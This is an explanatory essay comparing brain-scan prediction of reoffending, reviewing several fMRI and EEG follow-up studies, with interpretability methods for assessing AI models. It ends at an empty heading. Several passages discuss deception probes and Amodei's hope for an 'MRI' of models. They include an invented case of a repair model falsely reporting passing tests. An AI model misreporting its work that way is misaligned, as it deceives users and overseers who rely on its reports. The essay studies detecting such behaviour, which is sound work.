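# Predicting human offending from brain scans and assessing AI models from their internals

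## What an assessor can see in a brain and in a model

Neuroprediction is the use of measures of brain structure or activity to forecast a person's later behaviour. Most of the research on offenders concerns recidivism, a new offence after a conviction or release, which researchers usually count from records of rearrest or reconviction. Researchers also try to detect intentions and lies from brain activity. Similarly, developers of artificial intelligence want to know before they release a model whether it will deceive its users or act against instructions, and its answers to test questions may not reliably predict this. Some researchers therefore study the computation inside the model, a field called interpretability. White-box assessment draws on a model's internals, while black-box assessment uses only its inputs and outputs.

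A brain scanner records a slow and indirect trace of what neurons do, whereas a model's developer, or an outside assessor given access by the developer, can copy every number the model computes. If poor measurement is what limits forecasts about offenders, complete access should make forecasts about models much better. But the main difficulty may be working out what a measurement implies about conduct, and much of that difficulty would remain even with full access.

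### How assessors ordinarily judge the risk of reoffending

Courts, parole boards and secure hospitals asked for forecasts of offending long before anyone proposed using brain scans. Slobogin (2026) describes three methods in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*. In a clinical evaluation, the expert weighs whatever seems relevant. In structured professional judgement, the expert considers only a set list of factors (20 in one well-known scheme) but still decides the overall verdict. An actuarial instrument also fixes the points for each factor, and the evaluator adds them up and looks up how often people with similar totals reoffended.

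Most of the factors are ordinary facts about a person's life. *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* (Tortora, Meynen and colleagues, 2020) separates static factors, such as criminal history and childhood abuse, from dynamic ones that can change, such as drug use, employment and impulsivity. OxRec, a tool for predicting violent reoffending after prison, uses 14 routinely collected items, including age, previous violent crime and alcohol or drug disorder. It takes under ten minutes to complete, according to *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country*. The Psychopathy Checklist–Revised takes more work, because the assessor interviews the person, reads the file, and rates 20 items, such as lack of empathy, pathological lying and early behaviour problems, at 0, 1 or 2 (*A Latent Profile Analysis of Violent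 Offenders Based on PCL-R Factor Scores*). The conventional threshold for psychopathy in North America is 30 points out of 40.

A few of these facts account for much of the predictive accuracy. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, examined COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. COMPAS draws on over a hundred pieces of information, but according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the pair matched its accuracy using only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions. A brain scan would have to improve on predictions from information that a clerk can take from a file in a minute.

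*Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* (Haveman, Jin and van Dongen, 2026) puts the predictive accuracy of current tools at 65–75%.

### What "accuracy" measures

A percentage of that kind can measure two different things. One is plain accuracy, the share of yes-or-no forecasts that turn out right, which misleads when few people reoffend. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) used one set of 1,000 defendants, 11% of whom were rearrested for violent crime. COMPAS was 89% accurate on that set, the same as a rule predicting that nobody reoffends.

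The area under the curve (AUC) instead measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later reoffended had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Lin and colleagues write it as Pr(r(X₁) ≥ r(X₀)), where X₁ is the reoffender, X₀ is the non-reoffender and r(x) is the risk that the tool or assessor reports for x. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Slobogin finds that AUCs for risk assessment are generally above 0.6 and very rarely above 0.75. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, pooled independent tests of four tools on patients discharged from secure hospitals and got AUCs between 0.64 and 0.72 for violent reoffending. They rated 49 of the 50 studies in their review at high risk of bias, largely because almost none had checked calibration, such as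 whether about 20% of the people given a 20% risk reoffend. Reported AUCs for tools built with machine learning are somewhat higher, ranging from 0.69 to 0.82 in the earlier studies listed by Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues (2025) in *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*.

Added value is the amount by which a new measure improves prediction over cheaper information that is already available. A measure's own AUC does not determine its added value, as an invented example shows. Six people, A to F, leave prison, and only A and B reoffend. Each has a checklist score and undergoes two brain scans, X and Y. An unfavourable result on either scan adds two points to the score.

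| Person | Reoffended | Checklist | Scan X | Checklist + X | Scan Y | Checklist + Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 9 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| B | yes | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| C | no | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| D | no | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| E | no | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| F | no | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| AUC | | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

Pairing each of the two reoffenders, A and B, with each of the four non-reoffenders gives eight pairs. The checklist ranks A above all four non-reoffenders and B above only E and F, so it orders six of the eight pairs correctly, a score of 0.75. Each scan alone scores 0.625 if a tie counts as half a correct pair. Adding scan X to the checklist moves B above D, so the combined score orders seven pairs correctly and the scan's added value is 0.125. Scan Y adds points only to the people the checklist already ranked highest, as a scan might if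 it mainly detected youth, so its added value is zero.

Whether an improvement shows up can also depend on the measure used. When Lin and colleagues gave their statistical models ten more risk factors, such as employment and substance use, the models got better at ranking people by risk, but their yes-or-no forecasts were hardly more accurate. Almost everyone's estimated risk stayed below 50%, so the best forecast for them was still "no".

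The example is also too easy, because someone who awards the two points after seeing who reoffended can nearly always find some feature of a brain scan that moves B up the list. An out-of-sample test guards against this by checking the rule on people whose data were not used to make it. Tortora and colleagues warn that even the usual substitute, repeatedly splitting one group into a part for fitting and a part for testing, gives inflated and unstable results when the group is small.

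### What a brain scanner records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the activity of neurons indirectly, through oxygen in the blood near them. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen slightly distorts the magnetic field around it, which weakens the scanner's signal. When the neurons in a region become more active, nearby vessels widen and deliver more oxygen-rich blood than the neurons need. The concentration of oxygen-poor haemoglobin falls, so the signal rises, often by 1% or less in a task that involves thinking.

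Functional MRI is coarse in space and time. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, commonly two or three millimetres on a side. Each voxel holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the scanner records only their combined signal. Neurons fire within milliseconds, but the blood response to a brief event peaks about five seconds later and takes ten seconds or more to subside. Small head movements can change the signal by as much as thought does.

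The raw signal also has no natural unit, so a single reading means little. Researchers usually measure the signal during two tasks, or two kinds of trial within one task, and subtract one from the other. In a go/no-go task, for instance, a person presses a button when a common letter appears and must hold back when a rare one does. Researchers can subtract the average signal on correct presses from the average on trials where the person wrongly pressed. If a region averages 1,010 on the errors and 1,004 on the correct presses, they attribute the difference of 6, or about 0.6%, to the processing of errors.

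That attribution holds only if the two kinds of trial differ in no other way. A person who has just made a mistake may also be surprised or annoyed, and the subtraction cannot separate these reactions. Newer methods are more sensitive because they detect patterns across many voxels at once instead of a rise in one place, but they still start from the same blood signal.

### What a developer can record from a model

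A language model is a long calculation. Software splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms the list by arithmetic with the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The intermediate results for a given input are called activations, and they change with every token. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each list produces about 655,000 activations per token in the lists passed between layers alone.

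The computer has to hold all of these numbers to run the model, so an assessor with access can simply save them. The saved numbers are free of the delay in the blood response and the blurring of neurons within a voxel that affect brain scans. The assessor can also replay the calculation, because the same weights and text give the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences when the hardware does the sums in a different order. Chance normally enters when the software draws the next token from the model's probabilities, and a saved transcript shows which token it drew. If the model browses the web or runs programs, the assessor must also save the results it received, since a page may have changed by the next day.

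An assessor can return a model to the same point a thousand times and change one word on each run. This isn't possible with a person, because a man who has done the go/no-go task once has practised it, and a second scan examines a slightly different brain. The assessor can also change the model's activations and observe the effect, a technique called steering. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, describes a version of the Claude model in which his company, Anthropic, amplified the activity that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The altered model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

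An assessor can record a model's activations exactly without knowing what they mean. Amodei calls the contents of a model "vast matrices of billions of numbers" and concedes that it is not obvious how they carry out cognitive tasks. Single artificial neurons mostly respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into a much larger number of components, many of which respond to something a person can name. Anthropic used one to find over 30 million such components, which it calls features, in a mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. People cannot label that many by hand, so another AI system proposes what each feature means. An assessor who reads the label "hedging" next to a feature is therefore relying on an interpretation.

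### From a measurement to an act

An assessor who uses a recording to forecast what a person or model will do makes three inferences. The assessor infers an internal state from the measurement, a disposition from that state, and an act in particular circumstances from the disposition. A disposition, or propensity, is what a person or model tends to do in given circumstances, rather than what it is able to do. The inferential gap is all the inference between the measurement and the conclusion about intent or future conduct.

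In one invented case, a 24-year-old man who is in prison for assault and due for release does the go/no-go task in a scanner. In another, a company is considering a model for repairing software. An assessor records the model's activations while it writes that all the tests on a program have passed, when two have failed.

After the man makes an error, the signal in his anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, rises less than most people's, and the assessor concludes that his brain registers mistakes weakly. But Tortora and colleagues link the upper part of that region to impulse control as well as error processing, and Haveman and colleagues also link the region as a whole to emotional regulation. A sleepy or indifferent participant might produce the same reading. The assessor has moved from what Haveman and colleagues call neural data, which reflect the brain's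 structure and function, to what they call mental data, which arise when someone interprets neural data to infer intentions or other mental processes. For the software model, the assessor uses a probe, a simple classifier that researchers have trained to detect one property, in this case deception, from the model's activations. The probe gives the sentence about the tests a high score, and the assessor concludes that the model internally represents the claim as false. But a probe can also respond to something that merely accompanied deception in its training examples, such as talk of failure.

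Even if both readings are right, the assessor of the man must still infer a tendency to hit people when angry from a weak response to errors in a letter game. According to Haveman and colleagues, imaging can identify lasting abnormalities but not the temporary state a person was in during an offence, and neuroprediction is accurate mainly for groups, so a figure for men with similar scans is much less informative about this man. The assessor of the software model has one false report and wants to know whether the model tends to misreport whenever it fails at a repair. Replay is an advantage here, because the assessor can give the model thousands of impossible repairs and measure how often it reports falsely. That rate applies to the company's own work only to the extent that the work resembles those repairs.

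Even a well-established tendency does not settle whether a person or a model will act on it. Whether the man assaults someone in his first year after release depends on whether he drinks, whether he finds work and who provokes him. Whether he appears in the statistics also depends on the police. Ogonah and colleagues found that 47 of their 50 studies measured the outcome by new criminal offences or recidivism, mostly from official records. Whether the model misreports a repair to a particular customer may depend on its instructions, the tools it can use, the difficulty of the job and any sign in the input that someone will check the result. The assessor can reproduce any circumstances she thinks of, but she cannot list all those that customers will create.

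### The MRI comparison

Amodei wants interpretability research to produce "the analogue of a highly precise and accurate MRI" for AI models. In the long run, he wants this "brain scan" to have a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users get round a model's safeguards. Developers would alternate scans with training, much as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. He wants to look inside models because outward behaviour is unreliable evidence when testing for deceit. He compares black-box testing to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

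The comparison with hospital MRI is too favourable to the model checkup. A scan that finds a tumour establishes a fact about anatomy, which a surgeon can confirm with a biopsy. Lying, deceiving and seeking power are dispositions, so an assessor using the checkup to detect them would have to make two of the three inferences. The human procedure that attempts the same thing is the scan of an offender before release. The comparison also leaves out that models are easier to study because, unlike patients, they can be rerun.

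Amodei acknowledges that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, they would still have to work out how to use that knowledge to reduce risk. He also advises developers against training a model on the outputs of interpretability tools, because that would destroy the tools' value as an independent check. Still, he would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, and he says Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

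## Follow-up studies of released offenders

Researchers test whether brain scans help predict offending by scanning people before release, waiting several years, and then searching criminal records for new arrests or convictions. Few teams have done this. The best-known results, from one group of men in New Mexico, suggested that a scan could noticeably improve predictions. A later test on several hundred more prisoners in the same state found no reliable improvement for men, and in women the link between brain activity and rearrest was in the opposite direction.

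### The 96 men in New Mexico

In *Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (2013), Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues scanned 96 male prisoners during the go/no-go task and followed them after release. *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, Allen's 2021 doctoral dissertation, supervised by Aharoni, describes the method in detail. The men saw about 490 letters, each for a quarter of a second, and were supposed to press for an X but not for a K. Because 84% of the letters were Xs, pressing became a habit, and the men often pressed for a K by mistake.

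For each man, the researchers averaged the difference in signal between these errors and correct presses over a sphere with a 14-millimetre radius in the anterior cingulate cortex. They strengthened the design by positioning the sphere using scans of 102 healthy adults who were not offenders, so they could not pick a spot that happened to separate the men who reoffended from the rest.

The team then tracked arrests for up to four years. Among the half of the men with lower cingulate activity, 60% were rearrested, compared with 46% of the other half. The average time to rearrest was about 25 months in the low-activity half and 32 months in the high-activity half. Aharoni and colleagues estimated that men with low activity had about double the odds of rearrest of men with high activity, after adjusting for the other risk factors they had measured.

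Men in the low-activity half were only 1.3 times as likely to be rearrested as men in the other half, a smaller difference than a doubling of the odds suggests. Their chance of rearrest was 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, compared with 46%, or odds of 0.85 to 1, so the odds differed by a factor of nearly 1.8 even before any adjustment. With 48 men in each half, these percentages correspond to about 29 rearrested men in the low-activity half and 22 in the other. Forecasting rearrest for only the men in the low-activity half would have been right for 55 of the 96 men, compared with 51 if rearrest had been forecast for all of them.

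The gap of 14 percentage points also has a wide margin of error, about 20 points either way for two groups of this size. The team relies on a stronger analysis called a Cox regression, which uses how long each man stayed free of arrest as well as whether police arrested him. It can also include men whom the researchers followed for only part of the period. For this analysis, the team used each man's actual level of cingulate activity instead of sorting the men into two halves, and the association between low activity and rearrest was statistically significant.

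### How much the scan improved the forecasts

Aharoni and colleagues published their data with the paper, so others could check how well the scans predicted arrests in men who were not used to build the model. Poldrack (2013), in *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?*, did so within weeks, with statistical help from Jeanette Mumford. He first reran the Cox regression and got the same estimates as the original team. He then split the men at random into ten parts, fitted the model to nine and predicted arrests in the tenth, until each part had served once as the test. He repeated this 100 times with different random splits.

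Poldrack scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an arrest counts as 1 and no arrest as 0. A forecast of a 60% chance of arrest scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if an arrest follows and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

With the 2013 figures, splitting the men by brain activity improves the Brier score only slightly. About 53% of all the men were arrested again, and forecasting a 53% chance for every man gives a score of 0.249. Forecasting 60% for the low-activity men and 46% for the others lowers it to 0.244. Each forecast is still close to a coin toss, because the half a man belongs to is only weakly related to whether he is arrested again.

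Poldrack's version of the score averages over the 48 months after release. It starts low because hardly anyone has a new arrest in the first weeks, which makes early predictions easy. A model that gave every man the same curve of risk over time scored 0.214. A model that used cingulate activity scored 0.207, about 3% better, with most of the gain appearing between 20 and 48 months after release. Adding age lowered the score to 0.203.

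Poldrack accepted that the scan carried some information about rearrest but called the added predictability "exceedingly small". His comparison also favours the scan, because the baseline model used no information about the men, whereas a parole board would already have a man's age and record. He warned that some unmeasured fact about the men's background or behaviour might have predicted rearrest just as well.

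### More results from the same men

In 2014 the original team published a further analysis, this time reporting how well their models ranked the men. According to Allen, the AUC was above 0.75 with cingulate activity in the model and 0.68 without it. The other predictors were age at release, two factor scores from the Psychopathy Checklist, and the interaction between those two scores. One factor covers interpersonal and emotional traits such as glibness and lack of empathy, and the other covers an impulsive, antisocial way of life.

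A gain of about 0.07 in AUC would be worth having, but some of it is bound to come from the model fitting the quirks of this group. The researchers fitted a model with five predictors to about 50 rearrested men and then measured how well it ranked the same men. When a reader of Poldrack's post asked him about a newer paper by the team, apparently this one, he replied that it did not test the model on people outside the sample.

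*Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest* (Steele, Claus and colleagues, 2015) added electroencephalography (EEG) for 45 of the 96 men. These men repeated the go/no-go task in a separate session while electrodes on the scalp recorded electrical activity. EEG cannot locate activity precisely, but it tracks changes within thousandths of a second. A mistake is usually followed by a negative wave at about 50 milliseconds, which researchers link to detecting the error, and a positive wave at 200 to 400 milliseconds, which they link to evaluating it.

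Men with a larger positive wave were more likely to be rearrested. The negative wave did not predict rearrest, and in this smaller group neither did cingulate activity on its own. Steele and colleagues then trained a program called a support vector machine to predict which men would be rearrested. They left out one man at a time, trained the program on the others and had it classify the man left out. The best version used the EEG waves and cingulate activity together. It classified 78% of the men correctly and identified 83% of those who were rearrested, which is the figure given in the paper's abstract.

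The program correctly classified 20 of the 24 men who were rearrested (83%) and 12 of the 17 who were not, for an overall accuracy of 78%. Predicting that every man would be rearrested would have been right 59% of the time. With only 41 men, the margin of error on the overall accuracy is about 13 percentage points either way.

Leaving out one man at a time keeps the program from training on the man it classifies, but does not correct for the number of versions tried. Steele and colleagues compared eleven combinations of measures, whose accuracy ranged from 61% to 78%, and emphasised the best. When researchers choose the best version after seeing the scores, part of its advantage is usually due to chance. Adding age, psychopathy scores, and drug and alcohol problems to that combination reduced its accuracy to 73%, although age and psychopathy scores are among the better-established predictors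 of reoffending. In a group this small, extra information can reduce accuracy by giving a program more chances to learn patterns that do not hold for other men.

Kiehl, Anderson and colleagues, in *Age of gray matters* (2018), used brain structure instead of activity. Young people reoffend more than older people, but two 25-year-olds may differ in how far their brains have matured, so the team tried to measure age from the brain. In scans of 1,332 incarcerated males aged 12 to 65, they separated the variation in grey matter into components, each a pattern of regions that tend to vary together. Nineteen components based on grey matter volume accounted for 68% of the variation in age, and 19 based on density accounted for 71%.

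The team then applied these components to a sample that the abstract describes as new, but which consists of 93 of the 96 men from 2013. The components still predicted age well, accounting for 59% of the variation by volume and 67% by density, so this part of the work passed a proper out-of-sample test.

The evidence about rearrest is weaker. Kiehl and colleagues searched the 38 components for those that best separated the rearrested men from the others, kept seven, and then tested whether those seven predicted rearrest in the same 93 men. Age in years accounted for 3.2% of the variation in the outcome, two volume components for 12.5%, and five density components for 17%. The paper presents this as an almost fourfold improvement on chronological age. But the researchers had picked the components for their link with rearrest in these same men, which gave the components an advantage over age.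 Adding predictors to a model also raises this percentage, even when the predictors are useless.

The scan also could not replace age as a predictor. The team compared models using the Akaike information criterion, which is lower for models that fit the data closely with few parameters. The model with the volume components, psychopathy scores and other measures scored 337.2. Adding age in years improved the score to 330.4, and age was a significant predictor alongside the components. Kiehl and colleagues note that finding out someone's age is much simpler and cheaper than scanning their brain.

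Allen used the New Mexico men again, this time choosing the brain regions from scans of 442 other offenders instead of healthy volunteers. At twelve months, a model for non-violent rearrest had an AUC of 0.676 without the scan, 0.715 with cingulate activity, and 0.702 with activity in the left insula, a region involved in noticing important events. These results support the choice of region, but the rearrest data came from 95 of the same men. Agreement between papers that share participants is weak evidence, because any chance peculiarity of the group would affect all of them.

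### Patients in Malmö and young men in Rotterdam

Two European groups have studied other people. *Prediction of recidivism in a long-term follow-up of forensic psychiatric patients* (Delfin, Krona and colleagues, 2019) covers 44 people in the Malmö area of Sweden whom courts had sent to secure psychiatric care. Most had a psychotic illness, and five were women. Doctors had scanned them with SPECT as part of the court's psychiatric investigation. In SPECT, the patient receives an injection of a weakly radioactive substance that collects in the brain in proportion to blood flow. The scan gives a single picture of the brain at rest, which is too blurred to isolate a small region such as the anterior cingulate.

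Over an average of ten years, 16 of the 44 had a new conviction, seven of them for violence. The researchers built one model from nine ordinary risk factors, including age, age at first crime, psychopathy score and substance use disorder, and another that added blood flow in eight large brain regions. Both models were random forests, which combine the predictions of thousands of decision trees, each built from a random selection of the patients. Each patient's outcome was predicted using only the trees built without that patient's data. This tests the predictions on people outside the training data, but not on a separate group.

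The AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.81, the largest gain in any of these studies. The number of patients classified correctly rose from 28 (64%) to 36 (82%). A rule that nobody would reoffend would also have classified 28 correctly, so the model with only ordinary risk factors did no better than this rule on this measure. A scaled Brier score, on which higher is better, rose from 0.08 to 0.25. On a comparable scale, the improvement Poldrack found from cingulate activity was about 0.03.

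There are good reasons to doubt that the gain is so large. The fuller model used 17 variables, but only 16 people in the data had a new conviction. The most useful measure was blood flow in the right parietal lobe, towards the back of the head. The frontal lobes, where earlier work on antisocial behaviour had most consistently found differences, made no apparent contribution. Delfin and colleagues suggest that the parietal measure was useful because that lobe helps to hold back responses, but they call this explanation speculative and the study exploratory. Time at risk was also counted from when patients entered care, and 13 were still in care when the study ended, so some had far less opportunity to commit a crime than others.

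Researchers in Rotterdam followed 127 men aged 18 to 27 who had joined a day programme for young adults with several problems at once, such as debt, drug use and unemployment. About four in five had a criminal record. The researchers recorded the men's heart rate during a five-minute underwater film, took EEG recordings during a task that provokes errors, and scanned them during a go/no-go task. Like the New Mexico researchers, they compared brain activity during errors and correct presses, in almost the same sphere of the anterior cingulate. Over a median of 31 months, 61 of the men had a new arrest, 36 of them for a serious offence.

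The researchers measured accuracy with the C-index, which is similar to the AUC but also takes account of time. Here it is the share of pairs of men in which the model gave the higher risk to the one police arrested sooner. Background, past offences, drug use and behavioural traits gave a C-index of 0.68 for any offence and 0.75 for serious offences. Adding the biological measures raised these to 0.72 and 0.80.

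This gain came from resting heart rate and the two EEG waves, not from brain scanning. Cingulate activity was not linked to arrest, either when the men made errors or when they successfully held back a response. The researchers suggested that the difference from New Mexico might be due to the men's ages, to testing them outside prison, or to the scanner and data processing. These explanations are possible, but a measure that stops predicting arrest when any of these factors changes would be of little use to a court. EEG and heart-rate recordings are also far cheaper and quicker than an fMRI scan.

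The EEG results also differ between the two groups of men. In New Mexico, a larger positive wave was associated with rearrest, and the negative wave was not. In Rotterdam, smaller waves of both kinds were associated with arrest, but the link for the positive wave held only for serious offences and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The Rotterdam team also selected its measures based on how strongly they were linked to arrest in the 127 men, then calculated the gain in prediction using the same men.

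### Allen's larger test

The most demanding test so far is the final study in Allen's dissertation. It used 538 people, 290 men and 248 women aged 15 to 63, from the long-running research programme that had also supplied the 96 men. They had done the same task in the same mobile scanner, and Allen measured the same sphere, at the position taken from the healthy volunteers. A search of state and county records in August 2019 found that 47% had a new arrest for a felony, the more serious class of crime in American law, over an average follow-up of five years.

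The dissertation reports newly collected outcomes for 461 of the 538 participants, including 213 men and all 248 women. The other 77 men appear to come from the 2013 study, and Allen added updated records of their violent arrests. Allen's main analyses tested whether adding cingulate activity to a model with age at release and psychopathy scores improved its predictions of arrest within four years of release.

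In men, cingulate activity was not significantly associated with rearrest for felonies overall, non-violent felonies or violent felonies. Lower age at release and higher scores on both psychopathy factors predicted rearrest in the analysis of all felonies. The non-violent result matters most because Allen set out to reproduce the link between cingulate activity and non-violent rearrest found in the earlier New Mexico men, and reports that it did not replicate.

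The group was probably large enough to detect an effect of the size first reported. By a standard formula, a one-sided test comparing two equal halves of a group needs about 50 rearrests for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rearrest rate in one half. Close to half of the whole sample was rearrested for a felony, so the 213 men probably had more than 50 rearrests. Unlike the 2013 group, Allen's included some teenagers. For 70 men, Allen used scores from the youth version of the psychopathy checklist, but leaving those scores out did not change the results.

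In women, cingulate activity did not predict felony arrests in general within four years, but it did predict non-violent felonies, with a p-value of 0.046, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. Women with higher activity were more likely to be rearrested, whereas in the 2013 study of men, higher activity had gone with fewer arrests. Allen cites other research in which the relation between error-related activity and impulsivity differs between the sexes, so the difference may be real, but this study alone is weak evidence for it.

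All of Allen's p-values for the brain measure are one-tailed, so only results in one direction count as evidence against chance. Researchers can justify this when they have committed to a direction beforehand, and earlier findings had suggested that higher activity protects people from rearrest. The result for women was in the opposite direction. A two-tailed test, which allows for either direction, would double its p-value to about 0.09, and the result would no longer be significant.

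Even at face value, adding the scan raised the AUC for non-violent rearrest in women only from 0.681 to 0.695. Among a thousand pairs of one rearrested woman and one woman with no new arrest, the scan would put about 14 more in the right order. Allen also estimated the weight of each predictor from the women's own data. The formula from the 2013 men would have treated high activity as a sign of lower risk, and adding the scan would probably have made the ranking of the women worse.

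The dissertation's abstract gives a more favourable account, reporting modest support for using cingulate activity to predict felony rearrest in women and violent felony rearrest in men. The statement about men comes from a supplementary analysis that dropped the four-year limit. In that analysis, men with low activity were 1.27 times as likely to be rearrested for a violent felony, but the difference was not significant (one-tailed p = 0.082). The analysis covered all 290 men, including the 77 who seem to come from the 2013 study, so it was not an independent test.

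The supplementary analysis was more favorable to the result for women. Without the time limit, higher cingulate activity was still associated with non-violent rearrest, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.018, which would remain significant if doubled for a two-tailed test. But this analysis covers the same women and many of the same arrests as the four-year result. Altogether, Allen tested the brain measure in eleven combinations of sex, type of crime and length of follow-up. If the measure had no predictive value and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be 43%. The tests overlap, so the true chance is somewhat lower, but one or two weak positive results are not surprising.

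In the discussion, which is a fairer summary than the abstract, Allen warns against reading too much into the findings, given the null results and the difference between the sexes. Allen also questions whether this kind of brain activity will ever predict well enough to justify its use in risk assessment.

### Why the early gains shrank

The studies that report accuracy with and without biological measures show a pattern. The gain falls as the number of people rises.

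| Group | People | Outcome | Accuracy without biological measures | Accuracy with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malmö patients | 44 | Any new conviction | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| New Mexico men, 2014 analysis | 96 | Rearrest | 0.68 | Over 0.75 | Over 0.07 |
| Rotterdam men | 127 | Any new arrest | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| New Mexico women | 236 | Non-violent felony arrest | 0.681 | 0.695 | 0.014 |

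Accuracy here is the AUC, except for Rotterdam, where it is the C-index. The groups differ in country, illness, sex and type of measurement, and four rows are too few to establish a rule. But this pattern would appear if small samples overstated the effect. The men in Allen's study would extend the pattern, since cingulate activity had no significant effect for them.

Small studies overstate effects because their results vary more by chance and researchers notice the large ones. The Malmö study had 16 reoffenders and 28 others, so the 95% confidence interval around its AUC of 0.69 runs from roughly 0.52 to 0.86, which includes the improved figure of 0.81. Comparing two models on the same patients is somewhat more precise than this interval suggests, but not precise enough to tell whether the true gain is 0.12 or 0.02. If the true gain is small and twenty teams each study 50 people, a few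 will find a large gain by luck. Those teams have a striking result to publish, so the first papers on a subject may well be theirs.

The remedy is to test a finished model on new people. Allen calls this the gold standard and notes that none of the earlier studies had met it. Poldrack's procedure and the leave-one-out method of Steele and colleagues partly do this, because each run of the model predicts outcomes for people whose data were not used to fit it. But everyone still comes from the same prisons and period and was scanned on the same machine. Allen tested the same brain region in new people, which is much better, but refitted the model to them. None of these teams tested a complete formula, with its weights fixed, on a different group of offenders.

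Another reason is that brain imaging can give very consistent results for groups while remaining poor at telling individuals apart. In Allen's data, errors raised the signal in all 32 regions that a study of healthy adults had identified, in men and in women separately. The rise in the men's cingulate region was so consistent that, if the values follow a bell curve, more than nine men in ten showed it. This makes the task excellent for finding where the brain responds to errors. But a forecast needs stable differences between one man's rise and another's, and those differences are small when a task affects almost everyone in much the same way.

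Any differences between the men's brain responses may not last. Test-retest reliability measures how well people keep their rank when researchers measure them twice. It runs from 0, when the second ranking is unrelated to the first, to 1. For the response of a single region to a task, reliability is often well below what a clinician would accept in a test of an individual. One cause is that each reading rests on few events. The New Mexico task contained about 78 Ks, and the men in the study by Steele and colleagues pressed wrongly at about a quarter of them in the scanner. A man's place in the ranking therefore depended on some 20 mistakes, and being tired that morning might have moved him to the other half.

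Unreliable measurement makes the correlation between a brain scan and later behaviour look weaker than it is. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the scan's reliability. If the true correlation between cingulate activity and reoffending were 0.3 and the scan's reliability were 0.4, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.19, and they would need about two and a half times as many people to detect it as they would with a perfectly reliable scan. This noise should make effects look too small on average, but when a study is small as well as noisy, only an unusually large estimate reaches statistical significance, so the estimates researchers report as findings tend to be too big.

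Assessors of AI models can avoid this noise by using replay, but complete access to a model does not solve the problem of selection and can make it worse. Kiehl and colleagues picked seven of 38 brain components by comparing 50 rearrested men with 43 others. An assessor with a sparse autoencoder may have millions of features to choose from and only a handful of confirmed cases of misconduct to compare them with. Many features would match those cases by chance, and only a test on new cases could show which ones.

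Researchers can count only contact with the police or the courts, so that is the outcome even a perfectly reliable scan would have to predict. The data treat a man who commits burglaries without being caught as if he had not reoffended, and they count a mistaken arrest as a new offense. The studies also used different measures. Delfin and colleagues counted convictions in Sweden, while the New Mexico researchers counted arrests and left out minor violations of parole and probation. Steele and colleagues used a commercial background check that covered national, state and county records, whereas Allen's outcomes came from state and county searches, which may miss people who moved away.

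Errors in arrest records may not be random. A person who is slow to notice mistakes might commit no more crimes than anyone else but leave more evidence behind. Weak error signals on a scan could then be a real predictor of rearrest in every sample, but only because they predict who gets caught rather than who offends. Distinguishing these explanations would take a source other than arrest records, such as confidential interviews in which released people report their own offences. These studies did not use one for the follow-up.

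## Laboratory experiments on reading intentions and lies from the brain

Unlike the teams that followed released offenders, laboratory researchers set the task themselves, so they know what each volunteer chose or lied about without relying on police records. They have decoded simple choices from fMRI with roughly 55–70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and some studies of lying report 90%. The volunteers chose between options set by the experimenter and were scanned during the act or seconds before it. All of these results depend on the volunteers' cooperation.

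### How pattern decoding works

Decoding starts with many trials for which the researcher already knows the correct answer. Suppose a volunteer repeatedly plans either to add or to subtract while the scanner records two voxels. Their signals average 3 and 1 when he plans to add, and 1 and 3 when he plans to subtract. The total is 4 in both cases, so overall activity doesn't distinguish the plans, but a rule based on which voxel has the stronger signal can.

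Real patterns cover a hundred or more noisy voxels, so researchers use software called a classifier to find the weighting of voxels that best separates the labelled examples. They train it on most of the trials and test it on the rest, then repeat this with different trials held out, as Poldrack did with the New Mexico men. The average score on the test trials is the decoding accuracy. Researchers building probes for AI models use much the same procedure, with activations in place of voxels.

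The classifier can only output categories from its training data. If the volunteer is thinking about lunch, a classifier trained on adding and subtracting will still output "add" or "subtract". Researchers usually train a separate classifier for each person because the fine detail of the patterns differs from brain to brain.

### A hidden choice to add or subtract

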